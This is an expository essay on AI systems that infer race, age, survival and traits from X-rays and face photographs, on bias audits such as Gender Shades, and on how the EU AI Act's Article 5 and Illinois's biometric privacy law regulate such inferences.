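The models predicted the racial label that patients had given themselves. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. Forensic anthropologists predict the same kind of label from skulls.

A program could probably learn to tell from a page of handwriting whether someone went to school in France, Germany or the United States. Each country teaches letters and numerals slightly differently, and the program could combine dozens of faint clues that no reader would notice. Its success would not make the French a natural kind, and it would struggle with someone who had changed countries at age nine. The X-ray models also had to choose among only two or three groups, and the researchers had left out many of the patients who fitted none of them.

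Some of the clues may be anatomical. Gichoya and colleagues cite evidence that bone density differs on average between Black and white patients. Groups with different averages can still overlap heavily, as Morton's skulls did. But a model that combines many such differences can have a high AUC even if no single difference separates the groups.

### Why deleting the label is not enough

A diagnostic model can discriminate by race even if a hospital deletes race from its records before training it. Suppose 100 Black patients and 100 white patients have the same lung disease, but doctors recorded it for only 70 of the Black patients and 90 of the white ones. A model trained to reproduce these records will match them more closely if it gives Black patients lower scores. It can do this because the X-rays themselves contain enough information to separate the groups.

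Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can also learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers could remove racial information from X-rays, because it is spread through the whole image. Deleting the race label would stop a hospital from discovering that its model missed more disease in Black patients.

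But a model that could use race might not do so. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but they did not test this themselves. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites research in which models trained to diagnose a single disease contained about as much racial information as a network trained on ordinary photographs. This suggests that training the models to diagnose added little or no information about race.

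### What researchers have found since

Later research points to the way hospitals record images as a source of clues to race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* lists the patient's position as one of the main clues. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed and others standing up, so position becomes a clue if one racial group tends to reach hospital later in an illness.

*RadDiff* (2026), which presents software that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. Its developers trained a model on 5,000 chest X-rays each from white, Asian and Black patients. They also found that a model missed more disease in Asian patients than in white patients because it relied on irrelevant features of the images.

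Ultrasound videos of the heart gave a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models accurately predicted age and sex from these videos, but predicted race much less well, especially at another hospital. The models seemed to predict race by detecting known confounders. This makes it less likely that every medical image carries a strong racial signal.

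Differences in how the images were taken probably explain part of Gichoya and colleagues' result, but it is unclear how much. Their models worked even when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. Staff can still position patients differently on the same machine, so this test does not rule out the explanation.

Whatever the cause, the errors can harm patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, published in 2021, examined cases in which a model wrongly reports that a patient is healthy, which may leave the patient untreated. According to Gichoya and colleagues' summary of this research, such models would make this mistake more often for Black and female patients than for white and male ones.

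*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which tested 117 chest X-ray models, traces these differences to the shared decision threshold, the single cutoff above which a model reports disease. Suppose a model gives three sick white patients scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55, and three healthy ones 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Its scores for comparable Black patients are each 0.1 lower. In both groups every sick patient scores above every healthy one, so the AUC is 1. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the model misses the sick Black patient who scores 0.45. A cutoff of 0.42 would catch every sick patient, but the hospital would have no reason to lower it unless it had checked the results by race.

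### FaceAge and the date of death

FaceAge is a program that estimates biological age, meaning how far a body has aged, from a photograph of a face. Biological age, like honesty, is hard to observe, but it should be related to survival, so the program's estimates can be checked against hospital records of when patients died.

*FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs* (Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained on 56,304 pictures, many of actors, politicians and other well-known people. The program learned to predict their actual ages, with an average error of about four years for people aged 60 or over. The researchers assumed that the people pictured were in average health for their age. If so, a 65-year-old patient whose age the program estimates as 75 may be in worse health than most 65-year-olds.

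Among 4,906 Dutch cancer patients, each extra decade of face age was associated with a 15% higher death rate, after adjusting for actual age, sex and tumour type. The results were similar in two smaller American groups, where actual age did not significantly predict survival.

The detailed results of the FaceAge paper show that cancer patients' face age was 4.79 years above their actual age. The paper's summary misleadingly gives this difference "with respect to" patients without cancer. Those patients also looked older than they were, by a median of 3.41 years, compared with 4.55 for patients with cancer. Much of the 4.79-year gap may therefore come from comparing hospital snapshots with flattering pictures of famous people.

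The researchers also tested whether the program helped people predict which of 100 dying patients would live another six months. Given only photographs, ten doctors and researchers had an average AUC of 0.61. The doctors' AUC was 0.74 when they also had medical records, and 0.80 when they also had a risk score. The score combined FaceAge with facts from the records, so the improvement may have come mainly from better use of the records. A fairer test replaced actual age with face age in an existing risk formula. The patients the formula rated at highest risk then had a median survival of 0.21 years instead of 0.24, so it identified the sickest patients only slightly better.

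### Predicting survival directly

In *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)* (2025), Haugg, Lee and colleagues developed two newer programs, one that estimates biological age and one that predicts survival directly. In *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026), Mass General Brigham announced the study's publication in *Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026.

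They measured the programs with the C-index, which is roughly the chance that the patient with the higher risk score dies first. As with AUC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gap between face age and actual age had a C-index of 0.52 with the original FaceAge and 0.57 with the new version, though some of these patients were younger than those FaceAge was designed for. The program that learned from survival records reached 0.72. The quarter of patients it rated at highest risk died at more than three times the rate of the lowest quarter, after allowing for factors such as age and cancer type.

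Because deaths are recorded facts, these results could have been negative, and other researchers can check them at another hospital. The survival program did less well in the Netherlands, where a 0.1 rise in its score went with a 9% higher death rate, compared with 17% in the American test group. Its accuracy for different races is also uncertain, because about 88% of the American test group was white. For Hispanic patients, the data were compatible with anything from a slightly lower death rate to one 30 times higher for each 0.1 rise.

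Survival data support the claim that a face contains information about a cancer patient's prognosis, but they are weaker evidence that the programs measure biological age. Smokers looked almost three years older than other patients, and smoking can damage the skin and the lungs separately. Doctors also consider appearance when choosing treatments, so if patients who look old get gentler treatment and die sooner, the treatment may be part of the reason. Haugg and colleagues allowed for whether doctors aimed to cure the patient, but that broad category can't capture every treatment decision.

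FaceAge also does not give calibrated estimates of how long a patient has left, as *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images* (2025) points out. Harvard University's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) describes a study of 2,276 patients in which those whose faces aged faster between courses of radiotherapy had worse survival. Faster face ageing may be a useful warning sign, but it could show the cancer advancing rather than the patient ageing. The public can now try one of the tools with a selfie, although Rice (2026), in *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death*, reports that experts do not consider the technology ready for clinical use. Bontempi and colleagues warn that insurers could use such estimates to refuse cover.

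They could not check whether ethnicity affected their results for the Dutch patients, because the hospital did not record it.

### Gender Shades and official tests

For *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known audit of face software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had to create their own group labels. They tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs did not identify anyone, though people often cite the paper as a study of face recognition.

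Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and a dermatologist supplied the final labels. They divided the scale into lighter and darker halves. The last column of the table comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), for which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018.

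| Company | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions of their software. In the retest, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. This suggests that public criticism led the named companies to improve their software, although they may have improved most on the kind of picture they knew the auditors would use.

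Whether companies should sell such programs at all remained an open question even after error rates fell. A program can only guess gender from appearance, and it will misclassify some people however much data it has. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire features that inferred gender, age and emotion from faces.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory, runs much larger tests. In 2019 it reported that many face-recognition programs wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times more often for some racial groups than for others. Its 2024 evaluation of face analysis used about 11.5 million government photographs to test six programs that estimate age. An estimated age, unlike a guess about character, can be checked against a date of birth. Errors were almost always larger for women than for men, and they also varied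 with region of birth.

### IBM's million measured faces

In *Facing Identity*, Santo (2024) recounts that *Gender Shades* led computer scientists to call for datasets with more Black and brown faces. IBM responded in January 2019 by releasing *Diversity in Faces*, a set of labels for about a million photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr. The company wanted to help developers make face recognition fairer and more accurate.

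IBM's researchers argued that skin colour, age and gender could not fully describe how faces vary. Their software located points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, then calculated distances, areas and ratios from them. The researchers took many of these measures from the anthropometry of Leslie Farkas, a surgeon who had compared faces across ethnic groups. They also recorded facial symmetry, skin colour, and estimates of age and gender.

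NBC News reported in March 2019 that people in the photographs had not agreed to this use. Some later sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford objected that the researchers had let diversity mean whatever their software could measure.

The resemblance to craniometry is limited. Morton used measurements to rank races, while IBM's researchers wanted to know whether a dataset contained enough varied faces, and inferred nothing about anyone's mind. Companies that make respirator masks need similar measurements so that the masks fit, but IBM did not show that a dataset with more varied nose ratios would make a program's errors more equal. Distances measured on a photograph also depend on the lens and the angle of the head.

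Santo also describes an objection to the whole effort. Tawana Petty, a Detroit activist, worked to keep marginalised communities out of view of the city's police cameras. A dataset that helps the police recognise more Black faces may not be an improvement for someone in her position.

### The auditor's dilemma

Auditors cannot measure whether software harms a group unless they know who belongs to it, so refusing to collect that information can do harm. Collecting it can also do harm, because it creates labels that others can reuse and that people may come to treat as facts about nature.

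*AI pitfalls and what not to do* reports that most medical imaging datasets lack the information needed to test a model on different groups. *Faces or Models?* (2026) describes the same problem with age. Developers train facial expression software mostly on pictures of younger adults. If a test set does not record age, a program can have high overall accuracy and do much worse on older faces without anyone noticing.

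People can also come to treat the labels as facts. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025), a test of how well chatbots understand faces, puts the tasks of guessing race, gender and age under the heading "Bias and Fairness". Its multiple-choice questions about race count one label as the right answer, so a model can improve its score in that category by guessing people's race more accurately. A developer could use the same labels to train a program that sorts strangers by race.

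The choice of label affects how serious these problems are.

| Label | Who decides | Best suited to finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | The person | Unequal treatment of groups that a society recognises | Categories differ between countries, and some people decline to answer |
| Skin-tone scale | Usually an observer with a chart | Errors caused by cameras and lighting | Lighting changes the result, and people of the same race differ in tone |
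| Assigned race | An observer or a program | Treatment based on how someone looks to others | Observers disagree, and their guesses can pass for facts |

Self-reported race is the best label for X-rays, which do not show skin tone. A skin-tone scale is better for testing a webcam that fails to detect dark faces in a dim room. Assigned race can be useful for studying discrimination by strangers, who act on what they see, but auditors should record it as an observer's opinion.

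Wrong labels can also hide a disparity. Suppose a program makes errors on 10% of one group and 30% of another, and the groups are equally large. If observers mislabel a fifth of each group as belonging to the other, the measured error rates will be 14% and 26%. The measured gap is then 12 percentage points, while the true gap is 20.

Skin-tone results can differ between programs too. *AI-Face* (2024) compares programs that detect AI-generated faces. One wrongly flagged 18% of real light-skinned faces and 10% of real dark-skinned ones. Another's rates were 21% and 25%, rising to 33% for dark-skinned women. An auditor can't assume that one program's bias will appear in another, or that comparing skin tones alone will identify the group with the highest error rate.

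Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical datasets include self-reported race where possible, and that developers check their models by race, sex and age. This is reasonable, because hospitals often have the information already and a missed diagnosis can be fatal. The case for using race labels is weaker when a company would have to guess the race of strangers in photographs. Either way, an independent auditor could hold the labels separately and publish only the error rates, which would make the labels harder to reuse.

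### Auditing Morton

Morton would probably have passed a disparity audit, which would have compared his errors in measuring skulls across races. His surviving seed measurements show no significant difference between his errors for Caucasian and African skulls, and his few clear mistakes with lead shot did not consistently favour Caucasians.

Morton would have done worse if the auditor had compared the races' average scores, much as New York's hiring law compares selection rates. In 1839, his average skull capacity for Caucasians was 9 cubic inches larger than his average for Africans. He could have removed this disparity by adding 9 cubic inches to his measurement of every African skull.

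An auditor checking validity would have started with Morton's claim that the races differed in intellect and asked what evidence connected intellect with skull volume. Morton had none. The auditor would also have asked whether the skulls that happened to reach Philadelphia represented whole races, and how many in each group were women's. Adding 9 cubic inches to the African skulls would have made the averages equal, but it would have answered none of these questions, and the averages would still have been useless for judging anyone's mind.

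## The European Union's ban on inferring race and beliefs from biometric data

An auditor can show that a measure is invalid, as Morton's was, but usually can't stop people from using it, as a law can. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and its Article 5 bans some practices. Three of the bans cover much of what people have tried to infer from faces and bodies. They concern inferring traits such as race, beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data, predicting crime from a person's profile, and inferring emotions at work or in education.

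The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the Union's executive, interprets each ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the law means.

### When biometric categorisation is illegal

The ban on biometric categorisation applies only if five conditions hold. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must sort people into categories, do so individually, and rely on their biometric data. Its purpose must be to infer their race, political views, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation or sex life.

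The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking. The GDPR, the Union's data protection law, also requires that the data make it possible to identify the person. The AI Act has no such requirement, so a few rough measurements of a face can count as biometric data.

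The ban applies whether or not a system is accurate, so a seller can't escape it by proving that the software works or by admitting that it doesn't. The guidelines' examples of banned systems include one that "claims to be capable" of deducing race from a voice and another that claims to deduce religion from tattoos or faces. This approach is sensible because accurate and inaccurate systems can both do harm.

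The ban does not cover sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as headscarves and crosses, which the European Commission says are not biometric data. A program may also categorise faces if this is a minor part of another commercial service and technically necessary to it, as when an online shop shows customers how glasses would look on them. A social media company that inferred users' politics from their photographs to send them political advertising would not qualify, because the advertising does not technically require that inference.

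The Act also allows people to label or filter lawfully acquired biometric datasets. According to the guidelines, developers may need such labels to check that a dataset represents every group, and other parts of the Act may require the labels.

### Predicting crime and inferring emotions

Article 5 also bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The guidelines' examples include a police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

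The word "solely" does not let the police avoid the ban by adding trivial information, because the guidelines require any additional information to be "real, substantial and meaningful". Suppose the police score every football fan entering a stadium by his face and search the 50 with the highest scores. Adding the colour of each fan's scarf to the formula would not let them argue that they no longer rely solely on his characteristics.

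The ban does not apply when a system helps people assess someone's involvement in a crime and they already have objective, verifiable facts linking that person to it. It also does not cover predictions about places, such as which streets will have the most burglaries.

The ban on inferring emotions from biometric data applies only in workplaces and educational institutions. An employer may not use software to detect boredom, job satisfaction or burnout, and a university may not use emotion recognition in its admissions tests. Software that scored how nervous a job applicant looked in a video interview would probably be illegal too.

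The ban on inferring emotions at work has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the European Commission interprets narrowly. An employer may measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but may not use the results to judge that person's performance. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so the ban allows systems that warn lorry drivers who are falling asleep. A shop may also infer its customers' emotions, because the ban covers only its staff.

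### What the list leaves out

The ban on biometric categorisation does not cover personality, intelligence, honesty, age or sex. Some systems that infer these traits are legal but "high-risk", so their developers and users have extra duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists recruitment tools, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation among the high-risk uses.

The guidelines class biometric categorisation as high-risk only when it concerns characteristics that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. These include health but not age, sex or personality. The table shows how the rules apply to inferences from a face.

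| Inference from a face | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Banned, apart from the exceptions for datasets and for some commercial services |
| Future crime, from the face alone | Banned |
| Emotion at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Emotion elsewhere | High-risk |
| Health | Generally high-risk |
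| Personality, in hiring | High-risk, as a recruitment tool |
| Personality, age or sex, in advertising | Usually neither banned nor high-risk |

Article 5 also bans some forms of social scoring. The ban mentions "inferred or predicted" personality characteristics, so it could apply to some personality scores. But it covers only evaluations made over a period of time that lead to unjustified treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life. A score taken from a single photograph and used once does not fit this description well.

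Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, examine their data for bias, declare the system's accuracy and allow for human oversight. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring a validity audit. A developer would at least have to write down that a questionnaire score stands for conscientiousness, and an inspector could then challenge that assumption.

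### Dates, fines and enforcement

The Union amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it and give companies more time. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, reports that the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, states that the amendments also added two bans to Article 5, one on AI-generated intimate images of real people without their consent and one on child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both took effect on 2 December 2026. The amendments did not change the list of traits in the ban on biometric categorisation.

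| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Enforcement of those bans, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on generating intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems built into products, such as medical devices |

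Companies that break any of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The 7% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

By early 2026, no authority had announced a fine or other action under Article 5, which contains the ban on biometric categorisation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Nobody had therefore tested the ban's conditions and exceptions in practice.

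Enforcement is also divided among many authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum describes an Irish bill that would make the central bank, the workplace regulator, the media regulator and the data protection authority responsible for enforcing different bans. Anyone may complain to an authority, but they would first have to know or suspect that a system has categorised them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role.

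### How the text applies to five systems

A shop camera that labels each customer's ethnicity is almost certainly illegal. Article 5 uses the word "race" rather than "ethnicity", but a court would probably reject the argument that an ethnic group such as the Uyghurs is not a race, because accepting it would defeat the purpose of the ban. The shop also could not defend itself by saying it only wanted statistics, because the European Commission treats software that counts customers by age, gender and ethnicity as categorising them individually if it analyses each person's features.

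The shop might avoid the ban by recording skin colour instead of race, because the guidelines say that a system that sorts people by skin colour or eye colour is not banned. But if it recorded "darker skin" and told its guards to follow those customers, it would be doing much the same thing. A regulator could argue that the real purpose was to infer race, and laws against discrimination would still apply. A camera that detected headscarves would be harder to ban under Article 5, because the guidelines exclude clothing even when it reveals someone's religion.

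A personality score from a job applicant's photograph, like the Photo Big 5, is legal if it does not infer emotions or a banned trait. It counts as high-risk when an employer uses it for recruitment, but the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. Until then, the employer mainly has to comply with data protection and discrimination law. Even after that date, the Act sets no minimum correlation between such a score and job performance, so a developer who accurately declared a correlation of 0.17 with people's own questionnaire answers might still be allowed to sell the product.

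Skin-tone labels in an audit dataset are legal because they describe a visible feature without inferring race. Even if they did infer race, the exception for labelling datasets would probably protect them, but it covers only lawfully acquired data. To use the exception, an auditor who took a million photographs from the internet, as IBM did for *Diversity in Faces*, would have to show that collecting them was legal.

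The July amendments also added Article 4a, which sets conditions for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the text in its marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers may use such data only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and keep other parties from obtaining it. These are good precautions against reuse, but the last may hinder outside audits, because an independent auditor who held the race labels separately from the company might count as another party.

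An X-ray model that encodes race in its internal calculations without reporting it is not banned, because it is meant to diagnose disease and does not assign anyone to a racial category. A hospital would break the ban if it added a program that read each patient's race from those calculations and used the result to decide who got an appointment. As part of a medical device, the original model would generally be high-risk, so from August 2028 its developer would have to look for bias. Article 4a would let the developer use patients' self-reported race for this if nothing else would work.

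The EU bans programs that predict crime from a face alone, like the one Harrisburg University announced. But police may use a program that searches seized images of child abuse for scars, eye colour or the shape of an abuser's hands, which the guidelines give as an example of a legal use.

The Act is less clear about whether police may use a street camera that labels people by race. It exempts the labelling of lawful datasets, then adds "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, reads this as exempting law enforcement authorities from the ban entirely. The European Commission seems to read it more narrowly, as allowing police to sort datasets they already hold lawfully. The narrower reading fits the ban's purpose better, since the broader one would allow police to do what the Act forbids shops to do. But the wording supports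 the broader reading fairly well, and the Court of Justice may have to decide. Even under the broader reading, a separate European law forbids police profiling that discriminates on the basis of race.

### Whether the ban is too narrow or too broad

Stark and Hutson recount that Europe's data protection authorities called for a wider ban on using biometrics to group people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground on which the law prohibits discrimination. This would have covered sex and probably age, and would have stopped some useful products, such as a cigarette machine that estimates a customer's age. It would not have covered personality, because discrimination law does not usually protect people on the basis of how conscientious or sociable they look.

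The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which leaves another gap. Dawei Wang found that a program could infer sexual orientation, somewhat better than chance, from a thin border of a photograph, with none of the face showing. Such a program would probably not be processing biometric data, so the ban would not apply. The ban might also not cover a program that relied on glasses, since these are accessories. A ban on inferring sexual orientation from any photograph would protect gay people better than one that depends on which part of the photograph the program used.

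The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and it covers only systems that are sold or used in the Union or whose results are used there. Article 5 would apparently not stop a European company from selling ethnicity-detecting software to police outside the Union, though other laws might.

The ban still allows most research that studies discrimination or warns people about what software can infer, though a researcher might object that it makes such work harder. The Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, as well as testing before a product reaches the market. Kosinski and Yilun Wang could have done their study under these rules, although they would still have had to follow data protection law.

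The objection is stronger in borderline cases. The exemption for testing does not cover trials in real conditions, such as running an ethnicity-detecting camera in an open shop to measure its errors. The Future of Privacy Forum also points out that the guidelines treat some in-house development as putting a system into service, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption. A company that built a race classifier to check its own products could not be sure which rule applied. Releasing software for free does not exempt it from Article 5. A university that shared its code with other researchers would probably be safe, because the Act's definition of supplying a system requires commercial activity, but a company that did the same might not be.

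The ban could also affect some useful products, such as a phone app that describes photographs to blind people. Describing someone as "a Black woman in a red coat" assigns her a race based on her appearance and might be illegal, while "a woman with dark skin in a red coat" would be allowed under the guidelines. The user loses a little information, but this seems worth accepting for a rule that also stops shops and employers from sorting people by race.

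### Consent in Illinois and a complete ban

Since 2008, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has required private companies to inform people and get their written consent before collecting fingerprints, scans of face geometry or similar data. It does not restrict what companies may infer from the data, so a company with valid consent could use a face scan to guess someone's politics without breaking this law. The EU's ban applies even if the person consents.

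Consent offers little protection to people who have too much to lose by refusing. If an employer asks 200 applicants to agree to a face scan and interviews only those who sign, nearly all will probably sign, including many who dislike the idea. Consent is more useful when people can easily go elsewhere, for example if one of several similar photo apps requires a scan.

The Illinois law is stronger in two other ways. It applies whatever the company wants to learn, so a company that scans faces to score personality needs consent even though personality is not on Europe's list. It also lets people sue companies directly instead of waiting for a regulator. Stark and Hutson note that an American appeals court allowed Illinois residents to pursue a class action against Facebook over its use of face recognition. They add that the law forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from people's biometric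 data. But the law covers only private organisations, so it does not restrain the police.

Stark and Hutson want lawmakers to add what they call physiognomic AI to the practices such laws prohibit. They reject consent, notice and human review as substitutes for a ban, arguing that these would make the practice seem legitimate. They write that if employers measured skulls with calipers today, requiring human review would treat the problem as "making sure you have a supervisor". This is a strong argument against relying on review alone, since a recruiter can't read character from a photograph either.

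They also argue that lawmakers should declare the whole practice unfair and deceptive, so that regulators would not have to disprove each product's claims. Otherwise, a company could rename its honesty score "reliability" and make the regulator start again. Their rule would close the gap in EU law on inferring personality, but lawmakers would need to exempt useful medical programs from the rule's broad definition.

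Stark and Hutson cite two earlier American laws against phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the head. An ordinance in Azusa, California, forbids practising it for a fee, and a Georgia law allows counties to prohibit it along with fortune-telling and astrology. Neither law exempts phrenologists who can show good results. These laws dealt mainly with customers who chose to pay for a reading of their own heads, whereas an employer can now buy a reading of an applicant's face without the applicant knowing.
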